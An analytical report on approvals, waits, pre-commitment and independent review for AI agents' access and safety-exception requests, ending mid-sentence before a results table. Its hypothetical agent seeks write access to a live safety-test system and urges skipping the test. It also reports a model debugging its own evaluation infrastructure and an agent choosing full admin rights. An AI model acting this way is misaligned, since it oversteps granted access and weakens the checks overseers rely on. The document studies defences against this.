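# Procedural safeguards for high-stakes decisions made under deadline pressure with AI input

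## AI requests for access or exceptions, and four procedures for deciding them

Organisations that run important computer systems restrict who may change them and set safety rules that a product must meet before release. People regularly ask to get past both. A privilege change gives someone new access or authority, such as write access to a live system. A safety exception lets someone skip, weaken or postpone a safety rule or test in a particular case. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line or a browser to carry out tasks in many steps, now ask for these too, and people use the agents' analyses to support their own requests. Four procedures are meant to protect these decisions from haste, error and bad faith: approval by two people, a compulsory wait, rules fixed in advance, and independent review. All four are older than AI, and much of the evidence about them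 comes from medicine, aviation, banking and spaceflight.

### The evening before a launch

In a hypothetical case, a company that develops AI models plans to release a new one at nine in the morning. Its release checklist includes a safety test, but at six the evening before, the test stops halfway with an error and gives no result. The engineer on duty sets an AI agent to repair it. The agent can read the code and edit a copy of it. It finds the apparent cause in a file on the live test system, which runs every safety test and stores the scores. A setting in the file is wrong, and at eight the agent asks for write access to the system. In its summary, the agent says that the fault is in the test, not the model. It recommends skipping the test if the engineer refuses access, since an earlier version of the model passed three weeks ago.

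The agent makes the request, though on a task the engineer gave it, and the software's configuration determines who decides. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, describes a common arrangement. The agent works inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer, where by default it has no network access and can write only to its working folder. To go further it must request approval from the user, or from a second AI model if the user has chosen one as reviewer. If that reviewer refuses, the agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. The AI developer Anthropic made a similar automatic check the default in its own coding agent in August 2026, but its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If the launch-eve company has kept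 a default like OpenAI's, the engineer decides alone, even though a refusal would inconvenience her most.

She sees a permission prompt, a message in which an AI agent asks a person to approve one action before carrying it out. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, treats a prompt that shows only the proposed action as a design error. The reviewer also needs the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, sets a stricter standard. Under it, the person should approve one exact effect, with its targets, values, timing and preconditions, and should not treat the agent's own report as evidence. The request on launch eve falls well short of this standard because "write access to the live test system" specifies no file or value. The summary also presents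 only two options when there are at least two more, since the engineer could read the proposed change and make it herself, or the company could launch on another day.

Requests also differ in how easily their effects can be undone. UT Austin sorts an agent's actions by consequence and reversibility, with controls that tighten from reading files, to editing a private copy, to drafting in shared systems, to sending email or deleting data. How hard an action is to program doesn't affect its rank. Correcting one setting is easy to reverse if somebody kept the old file. Write access to the whole system can be harder to reverse because it includes the stored scores, and an overwritten score may be unrecoverable. Skipping the test is probably the hardest of the three to reverse, even though it changes nothing on any machine. The company can withdraw a model from its servers, but it can't undo what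 users did with it in the meantime.

### Three situations in one evening

The case combines three situations worth separating, because a procedure that works well in one may never start in another.

Sometimes the AI itself asks for access. Each request is explicit and comes at a specific time, so engineers can build the system to withhold access until the request is approved.

Sometimes a person requests the exception and the AI supplies an argument for it. For example, the engineer might forward the agent's summary to the release manager and ask to skip the test. The main danger in this case is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. There may be no technical barrier, since an exception can consist of an email and a reply.

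Sometimes the AI produces the evidence for a release decision. Suppose the engineer grants access, the agent corrects the setting, and the test runs overnight and passes. In the morning the release manager sees a pass on the checklist. That pass depends on a test that an AI agent altered the night before, but a procedure triggered by requests will not start, because nobody is requesting anything. Anthropic reported a real instance in the February 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic recognised that a model with bad aims could influence the tests meant to measure it, but judged the risk not significant in this instance, partly because it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus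 4.6. That reasoning is slightly circular, since the model had helped to maintain the infrastructure used to test it. Anthropic also warned that teams on compressed timelines may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

### The four procedures

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this sort of rule a "prescript". Someone must follow it before getting access, which gives a person an occasion to judge whether the access is necessary. The four procedures differ in when that judgment is made and who makes it.

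A two-person rule requires two authorised people to each approve an action before it can happen. It applies between the request and the grant, so on launch eve the engineer would need a colleague's approval as well as her own. *Dual authorization*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires each person to be capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. That condition is easy to forget at eight in the evening, when the only colleague online may know nothing about the test. The classic rationale appears in a passage from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005): once different people hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the lock. However, a single deception is enough if both approvers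 rely on the same misleading AI summary. A second AI does not satisfy the rule as defined here, because the rule requires two people, although Google Cloud allows its customers to appoint AI agents as approvers, for example to check a request against a support ticket.

A cooling-off period is a fixed wait before a request or decision takes effect, and it can apply even after everyone has approved. If the company imposes twelve hours on every privilege change, access approved at eight in the evening begins at eight in the morning, an hour before launch, and colleagues who had gone home get a chance to object. A twenty-four-hour wait would in practice postpone the launch. Engineers also put time limits on approvals, which require action before a deadline rather than after a wait. AWS recommends normally blocking a request if no reviewer responds in time, and in UT Austin's example an approval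 expires after fifteen minutes. A long wait can be combined with a short-lived approval only if somebody confirms the approval when the wait ends. Even then, in UT Austin's design, the software checks immediately before acting that nothing the approver looked at has changed.

Pre-commitment means fixing a rule for a future decision before the pressure arises, and making the rule hard to change. The company might have written down in the spring, weeks before the evening in question, that no model ships without passing this test, and that after any repair someone other than the repairer must rerun it. NASA used pre-commitment in spaceflight. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) describes the mission rules that NASA's managers, flight crews, controllers and contractors agreed on before each flight, so that nobody would have to work out in an emergency what to do and who had the authority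 to do it. The rules included go/no-go points, at which controllers decided whether to commit the spacecraft to the next phase. On Apollo 11, the crew was to abort if certain telemetry from the lunar module failed early in the powered descent, but to carry on and land if it failed later, near the surface. NASA could still revise the rules. It tested them in simulations for about three months before a launch and rewrote those that did not work, but every group concerned had to review the changes.

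Independent review is an examination of the evidence, before or after a decision, by someone who did not make the request, does not answer to those who did, and forms a view separately. On launch eve, the reviewer would be someone outside the launch team who reads the error log and the proposed change before reading the agent's account of them. A second approval is a weaker check, because a teammate can give it after looking at the same screen. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had specialist teams test the model and write a report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team then criticised. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. The critics were separate from the teams that wrote the report, but they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, points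 out that a reviewer needs both context and objectivity. Close colleagues have the context but also a relationship to protect, while an outside auditor may want the organisation to hire them again.

### Smaller grants, shorter grants and the emergency override

Much of the difficulty on launch eve comes from how much access is requested. Under the principle of least privilege, every person, program and machine should have only the access its task needs. Barrett and colleagues recommend building narrow tools that each do one thing, partly because a second approver can then be much more confident about what they are authorising. Here, a narrow request would be for permission to replace one named file with one particular text, which would give no access to the scores. Agents do not reliably make narrow requests. Anthropic reports that when someone there told an agent to set up read-only access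 to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it.

Expiring access ends after a set time or when the task ends. Google (2024) describes a practice in which engineers hold no permanent membership of powerful roles. They request temporary membership, give a business justification, get another person's approval and typically keep the access for less than a day. *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, 2026), a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, shortens this further for AI agents, whose credentials would last only as long as one task, often minutes. Nobody can widen a task that is already running, so more authority requires a newly authorised task. On launch eve, the engineer would therefore be deciding whether to start a separate job on the live system, and with what limits, rather than whether to let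 a half-finished repair continue.

Any system of approvals can also lock out the people who need to fix it, so many organisations keep an emergency override, which lets someone act without the normal approval but logs the action for later review. Engineers call this "break-glass" access, after fire alarms. Barrett and colleagues want few people to hold it, every use to be closely monitored, and regular tests to confirm that it works. At Google, even emergency access to the most sensitive services needs a second person's approval. The one exception is for lockouts, and the keys for it are kept offline in tamper-resistant hardware. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US government standard, has organisations define in advance the conditions for an override and the roles that may use it. Its examples of such conditions are threats to human life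 and events that threaten critical missions or business functions. A missed launch date doesn't threaten life, but a tired team could persuade itself that it threatens a critical business function, which is a reason to settle the definition when no deadline is pressing.

### Five questions to put to any procedure

A procedure can be judged by whether it applies to the case, whether it is followed, whether it catches errors, what burden it imposes, and how it is bypassed. It can do well on some of these criteria and fail on another, and most evidence bears on only one or two.

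Coverage is perhaps the easiest of these to get wrong. The launch-eve company may require two approvals for changes to its product but have no rule for changes to the system that tests it. UT Austin warns of a similar gap in software, where an unattended program that calls an outside service directly bypasses the permission prompts built into an agent's tools. Someone also has to decide which requests need to go to a person. AWS advises against leaving this to a language model that has read the untrusted material connected to the request, because hostile text could lead it to rate a dangerous action as low-risk.

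Whether people follow an approval procedure depends partly on what counts as following it. The log records a click as an approval. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone doesn't distinguish careful reading from habit. Barrett and colleagues note that an engineer may also feel too much social pressure to reject a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing at the desk, and they see little value in an approval system in which nobody can say no.

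The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that a reviewer lets through. A false alarm is a harmless request that a reviewer stops. A reviewer who refused everything would have a miss rate of zero but would be useless, so a figure for misses or false alarms means little without the other.

False alarms should be counted among a procedure's drawbacks, along with delay, staff time and attention drawn away from other work. For some decisions delay is dangerous, and NIST tells organisations to consider this before they require two approvals for actions that public safety may need immediately. In the launch-eve request, by contrast, a late release would cost the company money and perhaps cause some embarrassment, and the company can estimate both beforehand.

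Some bypasses are deliberate, and many are merely convenient. A user tired of permission prompts can let an agent run a whole class of commands without asking, which AWS regards as removing human oversight from that class. Barrett and colleagues observe that people who lack a proper place to run tests will run them on the live system. An emergency override that is used often can become a routine way to get access. The agent's launch-eve request itself includes a bypass, because it pairs a privilege change with a safety exception. If the company requires two approvals and a wait for write access but lets a release manager waive a test by email, every obstacle it adds to the access request makes the waiver more attractive.

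## Theory: what the procedures should achieve and how they can fail

The engineer on launch eve has to stop reading at some point and answer. Psychologists describe choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence over time and the running total moves between two boundaries, here "approve" and "refuse". The person chooses the option whose boundary the total reaches first. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* describes the drift as the average amount of evidence a person takes up per unit of time. Noise can still carry the total to the wrong boundary. The threshold is the distance from the starting point to either boundary, which represents how much evidence the person requires before answering.

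### A reviewer's threshold

If the total starts midway between the boundaries, with drift v, noise s and threshold a, the share of correct decisions is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

which follows from the error rate derived in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016). With v and s both equal to 1, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts accuracy from 88% to 73%. The average decision time in the same model is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²), which falls from 0.76 to 0.23. So a person who halves the threshold answers about three times as fast and makes more than twice as many errors.

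Instructions alone can change the threshold. In a memory experiment described in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, the fitted threshold was 0.17 when the experimenters asked for accuracy and 0.08 when they asked for speed. The fitted drift also differed, so the two parameters aren't quite as independent in people as they are in the equation.

Better evidence can make up for haste. Suppose the engineer sees the one line the agent wants to change instead of a paragraph about it, and this doubles the drift. A threshold of 0.5 then gives 88% again. But if the summary contains nothing relevant to the question, the drift is zero and accuracy is 50% at any threshold. For that case, *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* recommends gathering little or no evidence before choosing. An approver can also look elsewhere, since rereading a summary that never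 mentions the stored scores won't reveal the risk to those scores.

A reviewer may also start closer to one answer. Someone who has approved the last fifty requests, or has just read an agent's recommendation, plausibly starts nearer to "approve". The 2016 derivation has an extra term for the starting point, which gives one way to represent automation bias in the model. With v, s and a all at 1, a reviewer who starts at the neutral point approves 12% of harmful requests and refuses 12% of harmless ones. If she starts halfway between the neutral point and the approve boundary, she approves 36% of harmful requests and refuses only 3% of harmless ones. A manager who hears only complaints about refusals would think she had improved.

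The best threshold depends on how much harm mistakes do. Laboratory work usually assumes that people want as many correct decisions per unit of time as possible, and *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) uses this measure. Under it, a wrong answer wastes only the time spent on it. That may suit someone sorting pictures, but one wrongly approved safety exception can do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of thousands of correct decisions. An engineer who clears a queue of permission prompts as fast as possible is roughly pursuing the laboratory goal, which is the wrong goal for her work. Researchers developed the model mostly for choices that take a second or two, so its percentages don't transfer to twenty minutes with an error log, though the direction of the trade-off probably does.

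### What a second reviewer adds

A two-person rule should catch some of what one hurried person misses. How much it catches depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. If each misses a share m of harmful requests, and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests (m = 10%), both miss 1% of them when their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 5.5% when r = 0.5. At r = 1 they miss exactly the same requests, so the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

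Nuclear engineers use this formula in another form. THERP, a 1983 method for estimating human error in power plants, assigns a higher probability to a second error once a first has occurred. Its "high dependence" level is equivalent to r = 0.5, so a reviewer who normally misses 10% of harmful requests would miss 55% of those a colleague had already missed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that THERP's levels never had a documented basis, although analysts have applied them for four decades. Their own estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%. These came from successive actions by student operators on a simulator, with only one or two joint failures for each pair of actions, so they are weak evidence about two people reviewing one request, and a correlation of 0.5 remains a placeholder.

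Independent review works mainly by lowering the correlation between reviewers' misses, and this can matter more than skill. Suppose an insider misses 10% of harmful requests, and an outsider misses 20% because she knows the system less well. If their misses have a correlation of only 0.1, 3.2% of harmful requests get past both of them. With two insiders whose misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through. If both approvers on the eve of a launch read only the agent's summary, the correlation between their misses could be close to 1. It should fall if one of them starts with the error log.

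Adding a second reviewer can also make both reviewers less careful. If each misses 20% of harmful requests and their errors are correlated at r = 0.5, together they miss 12%, which is worse than one careful reviewer who misses 10%. The pair stops being better than that one reviewer when each misses about 17%, or about 32% if their errors are unrelated.

Psychologists call the underlying tendency "diffusion of responsibility". The Decision Lab's *Diffusion of Responsibility* recounts a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which students heard, over an intercom, what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were alone, 85% helped, compared with 31% of those who believed others were listening. The effect may well be weaker for approvers, because their names go into a log, whereas the students had no assigned duty. Experimenters have since looked for the effect in people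 who monitor automation in pairs, as in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018).

### Sagan's guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the September 11 attacks had prompted calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned that extra guards could reduce security in three ways. Each new recruit could be an insider who causes a common-mode error, which defeats every guard at once. Guards could shirk because they rely on each other. People could also overcompensate, taking more risks because they feel safer. Approvals can fail in the same ways. Both approvers may trust the same misleading summary, one approver may assume the other has read the log, or an engineer may submit a half-checked change because two people will look at it.

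It is unclear how strong these effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's illustration of shirking, in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, two guards together are 84% effective, three are 83%, five are 56% and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard cuts every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. No public data existed to show which assumption was more realistic, and Bunn proposed collecting some from exercises with mock attackers. Bunn also noted that adding guards can make each one more effective, since guards who expect to be overwhelmed may run. An approver with a colleague beside her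 may likewise find it easier to refuse a manager.

Even with Sagan's numbers, a second guard helps. Two guards do worse than one only if they also share errors. If each of two guards fails 40% of the time and the correlation between their failures (r) is 0.5, both fail 28% of the time, compared with 25% for the original guard alone. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* found a similar pattern. Common-mode error made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made the fall worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause a fall.

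When a check fails, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether the reviewers shirked or were all misled by the same error. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after reviews by more than 100 people. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects shirking, but the reviewers could also have shared a wrong assumption about the design. The two problems need different remedies. Making each person answerable for a separate part of the check may reduce shirking, but it does nothing about a mistake in the material that everybody reads.

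### How many approvals to require

Requiring more approvals also stops more harmless requests. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) models an organisation whose members judge projects imperfectly and which accepts a project only if enough of them approve. Raising the number required lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. The best number is higher when more of the incoming projects are bad or when the bad ones do more damage. In a chain of approvals, the best number of levels is lower when evaluation costs more.

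When harmful requests are rare, a second approval stops many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. Adding an equally good, fully independent reviewer raises these figures to 99% and 9.75%. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, then for every 100,000 requests the second approval stops 9 more harmful ones and about 4,700 more harmless ones. It is worth requiring only if approving a harmful request does over 500 times as much damage as stopping a harmless one, before counting the reviewer's time. If 1 request in 20 is harmful, that threshold drops to about 10 times. A company could therefore reasonably require two approvals to waive a release test, and one or none to edit a private copy of a file.

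When two people must approve a decision and the second reviews only what the first has approved, the organisation saves reviewing time but adds delay. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that this arrangement has the highest delay costs of those they compare. Under a deadline, it is probably better to ask both people at once, which also has the advantage that neither sees the other's verdict.

In what Sah and Stiglitz call a "polyarchy", any single approval is enough, and a rejected project moves on to the next evaluator. This can work well for ordinary economic projects. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour polyarchy to be more plausible than those that favour hierarchy, although a later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that using either one usually involves some inefficiency. A company can accidentally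 create a polyarchy for safety exceptions if it lets people take a refused request to somebody else. Two approvers who each independently miss 10% of harmful requests would then let through 19% of them, and ten would let through 65%. An AI agent can resubmit a request with almost no effort, so later approvers need to see that someone has already refused it.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose the same single reviewer handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. She stops 90 of the harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so under 2% of the requests she stops are harmful. For that share to reach half, her false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

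This is discouraging, because nearly every time she stops something, it turns out to be harmless and she has held up a colleague for nothing. She is right about 95% of the time when she checks carefully, but she would be right 99.9% of the time if she approved everything. A manager who judged her by the share of correct decisions would therefore be rewarding her for not looking. In drift-diffusion terms, her experience pushes her starting point towards "approve", and the pressure of the queue lowers her threshold.

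According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue, in which users grow used to prompts and approve them without scrutiny, is a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that people should review only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that review can become reflexive long before any failure reveals it.

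Sending fewer requests to a person might therefore stop more harm. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 coding-agent actions deliberately weighted towards hard cases. An automatic guard scored each action for risk and sent those above a cut-off to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfect for the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard sent everything to the reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through. At the best cut-off, it sent 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer stayed perfect for 50 reviews instead, 39% of dangerous actions got through if the guard sent everything, and 22% at the best cut-off.

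Turan says that the result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which was not fitted to real reviewers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which Turan credits with the idea of a reviewer who tires, also used simulated performance and assumed that every task is equally tiring. The benefit also depends on how well the guard tells dangerous actions from safe ones. If it could not tell them apart and sent the reviewer 64% of all actions, she would miss about a third of the dangerous ones.

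### What a wait is worth

A cooling-off period costs something every time and helps only when a request is harmful and somebody notices because of the wait. A hold pays when

chance of harm × loss × gain in detection > cost of delay

The gain in detection is the increase in the probability that someone catches a harmful request. Suppose the launch-eve request has a 2% chance of being harmful, and the loss would be $5 million. The tired engineer would catch the problem 60% of the time that evening, or 85% of the time by morning with help from colleagues. The hold is worth 0.02 × $5 million × 0.25, or $25,000. If waiting twelve hours costs $10,000 in idle staff and extra preparation, the company should wait. If a twenty-four-hour hold would postpone the launch at a cost of $40,000 without improving detection further, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were above 3.2%.

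The gain in detection is the easiest of these quantities to overestimate, and it is zero if nobody opens the file overnight. The hold could also move the rush to the last hour before launch, when the pressure to approve is probably greater. A wait therefore needs a named person with something new to examine, and preferably a launch time that can move. The inequality also omits any harmless requests that people wrongly refuse after longer thought.

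Sometimes the delay itself does harm. Suppose the agent wants access to stop a leak of customer records that is expected to cost $5,000 an hour. A twelve-hour hold would then cost $60,000 in leaks on top of the $10,000, far more than the $25,000 it is worth. A shorter hold can still be worthwhile. If two hours of checking raise detection by 15 percentage points, they are worth $15,000, against $10,000 in leaks and about $1,700 in other costs. The company should keep waiting only as long as more checking is expected to save more than it costs. It may also be able to hold the permanent repair for the full period but take the leaking server offline at once, since that is easy to reverse. Whoever wants the exception will usually estimate the cost of delay, so someone else should check that estimate too.

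### Binding oneself in advance

Few people will work through such estimates calmly at eight in the evening, which is a reason to settle the answer beforehand. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster made a story from Homer the standard example of binding oneself in advance. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. Elster defines binding oneself as making one decision now in order to be more likely to carry out another later. This makes sense for people who can predict that their judgment will be worse later. A release team can usually predict in the spring that it will be tired and eager on the eve of a launch.

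In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, provided the other side knows they have done so. A release manager who has no power to waive a test can easily refuse an executive who wants it waived, and people have less reason to ask. Schelling later described a Denver clinic where patients addicted to cocaine could deposit a letter confessing their addiction, which the clinic would send if a random test found cocaine. A doctor's letter might be addressed to the state medical board. Patients could still take the drug, but they couldn't quietly cancel the penalty, because the clinic held the letter.

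A rule that its author can waive lacks this protection. If postponing a launch costs $40,000 and a waiver takes one email, the rule will mostly hold when its author would have postponed anyway. NASA managers repeatedly waived a launch constraint on the Space Shuttle's booster joints before the Challenger accident. A company can make waivers harder to get by giving the power to someone with no stake in the launch, by publishing each one, or by delaying any change to the rule for thirty days, so that it can't apply to the current release. The power to rewrite the rule needs similar limits. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster stressed that people who write constitutions are often binding others rather than themselves, and a company's managers can likewise write rules that bind their staff but not themselves.

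Binding rules also reduce flexibility. Suppose teams make 100 requests to skip the test, of which 95 are harmless. A manager deciding on the night approves those 95 and wrongly approves 3 of the other 5. A firm rule refuses all 100, which prevents three harmful releases but causes 95 needless delays. If each delay costs $40,000, the total is $3.8 million, so the rule does better than the manager only if a harmful release costs more than about $1.3 million. Conditions written into the rule can restore some flexibility, as in the Apollo mission rules, where the response to failed telemetry depended on how far the descent had gone. No one can foresee every case, though, and a rule that blocks too much legitimate work creates what Norman calls the dedicated worker problem. The most committed employees bypass the rule, for example by propping open a locked door, because their deadline is certain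 and an accident is only possible.

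## Experiments on judgment under time pressure

Experimenters have tested directly how deadlines affect judgment by giving people more or less time for the same task. These tasks last from ten seconds to half an hour and are closer to an approval than the quick choices behind the drift-diffusion model. People who work alone do worse when hurried, as the model predicts. People with an AI adviser usually do worse too, but results differ on whether time pressure makes them follow wrong advice more often.

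### Hurry and stress without AI

*Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025) describes an experiment at the University of Melbourne with 42 people, mostly students. On one day, participants did a mock job interview in front of two unsmiling observers, then counted down aloud from 2047 in steps of 17. On another day, they did an easy version with nobody watching. After each session, they made 72 decisions about packing a backpack. For each decision, they saw eight items, each with a weight and a value, and had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination would reach a target value without going over a weight limit.

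Participants used up the full 40 seconds on about a third of these decisions, and stress seemed to reduce accuracy mainly on those. Among the 27 people whose cortisol, a stress hormone, had clearly risen, an increase of one standard deviation in cortisol was associated with a 4.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy on those decisions and no clear drop on the others. *Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026) reports that when a valid combination existed, accuracy fell from 83% to 57% under stress and time pressure together, because people became more likely to conclude that no combination would work.

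This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers did not assign participants to run out of time, and participants ran out more often on hard problems, so some of the gap probably reflects the difficulty of the problems rather than time pressure. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, and Doroc is now trying to replicate it. The result doesn't imply that a stressed approver will refuse more requests, because "no" in this task was a statement about arithmetic.

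Experiments that assign the time limit at random are more convincing. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Each person had to work on one of them without AI, and 47% solved it with unlimited time, compared with 33% with 30 seconds. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked people to write a reasoned decision based on seven documents. Those without AI averaged 2.8 points in ten minutes and 5.8 in thirty.

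### Measures of reliance on advice

Researchers measure reliance in several ways, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different measures. For numerical estimates, the usual one is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an engineer first estimates a 40% chance that a change is safe, an AI agent estimates 90%, and she then revises her estimate to 65%. Her weight of advice is 0.5 because she moved halfway to the agent's estimate. It would be 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the agent's. The measure does not depend on whether the agent was right.

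For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often measure reliance on AI with two percentages. Among people who were wrong at first and then got correct advice, relative AI reliance is the percentage who switched their answer. Among people who were right at first and then got wrong advice, relative self-reliance is the percentage who kept theirs. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. Self-reliance matters more for approvals, where it is the chance that an engineer who would have refused a harmful request on her own still refuses after reading the AI agent's case for it.

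### Whether hurry makes people follow wrong advice

The best evidence on experts comes from pathology. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first alone, then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA test.

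In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI joined it on the wrong side. This happened equally often with and without the countdown (19 times each), but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right, so wrong recommendations must have misled experts more often than that. But the figure may also be too high, because nobody repeated the task without AI. Some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates of the same image made two weeks apart.

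The increase in severity is also uncertain, because with 19 cases on each side and a standard deviation of about 20 points, a gap of 8 points could easily be chance. The finding on reliance is firmer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the experiment, found that the average weight of advice, adjusted to lie between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. This modest shift could matter more for a question of degree, such as how wide a grant of access should be, than for a yes-or-no question.

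Shaw and Nave found much heavier reliance, and time pressure barely changed it. Their participants could consult a chatbot that the experimenters had secretly set up to give confident wrong answers on about half of the puzzles. In an experiment with 359 people and no time limit, participants who consulted the chatbot on a puzzle it got wrong adopted its answer about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". But people who already knew the answer had little reason to open the chat, so the 80% figure applies mostly to people who wanted help.

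Shaw and Nave then ran the experiment with 485 people and gave about half of them 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit doesn't seem to have made participants more likely to follow wrong advice. Those with the limit followed it in 72% of the cases in which they consulted the chatbot, and those without the limit in 75%. The limit lowered accuracy with AI access from 52% to 39%, but running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may explain part of the fall. Participants with the limit also solved fewer puzzles by themselves.

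A countdown made people worse at telling good AI advice from bad in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 crowdworkers judge whether a review was genuine, see an AI's verdict, and then confirm or change their own. The AI was wrong half the time. Under one set of conditions, a correct answer earned a bonus only if it came within 30 seconds. When the AI's verdict came with a written explanation, this limit significantly reduced both AI reliance and self-reliance, so people rejected more good advice and accepted more bad advice. This pattern differs from simple deference to the AI, which would have increased AI reliance.

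The time limit was not very severe. People spent about 30 seconds on a review without it and about 20 with it, so they gave up ten seconds they could have used. One participant admitted to just going with the AI's decision in the timed cases. An approver who sees an expiry timer on a request might also answer well before she has to.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether any of this is happening. In Shaw and Nave's untimed experiment, people with AI access were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it, although half of the AI's answers were wrong. The pathologists were also more confident with AI, and they tended to feel more confident about AI-assisted estimates when they had relied more heavily on the AI.

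### Where hurried people gain from AI

Hurried people also have more to gain from correct advice. Across all their estimates, the pathologists' average error under the countdown was 15.3 percentage points alone and 12.2 with AI. Without the countdown, it was 13.6 alone and 11.7 with AI. The AI therefore seemed to offset some of the error that hurry added, though the improvement with AI was not significantly larger under the countdown.

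In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 emergency, surgical and critical-care clinicians on 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians listened to a case report of about 90 seconds, then had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no AI in three cases. In another three, an AI display summarised the information as it came in. In the other six, the display also gave recommendations at the end, three-quarters of which were correct. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no AI. The summary alone brought no clear improvement.

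It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the recommendations, because in about a third of the decisions the clinician had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. Wrong recommendations did surprisingly little harm. Clinicians who saw one ended with a wrong answer 34 times, but in 26 of those cases they had chosen that answer before seeing the recommendation, and they switched to it afterwards only twice. Everyone had the same 30 seconds, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have made the AI more or less useful.

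Zhi and colleagues varied both the time and the AI. Their 393 online participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle over water it had contaminated. They had ten or thirty minutes, and a chatbot that could answer questions about the documents was available for the first third of the time, throughout, for the last third, or never. Essays earned points for valid arguments, for references to the documents and for judgments about which sources to trust, and lost points for errors. The average scores were:

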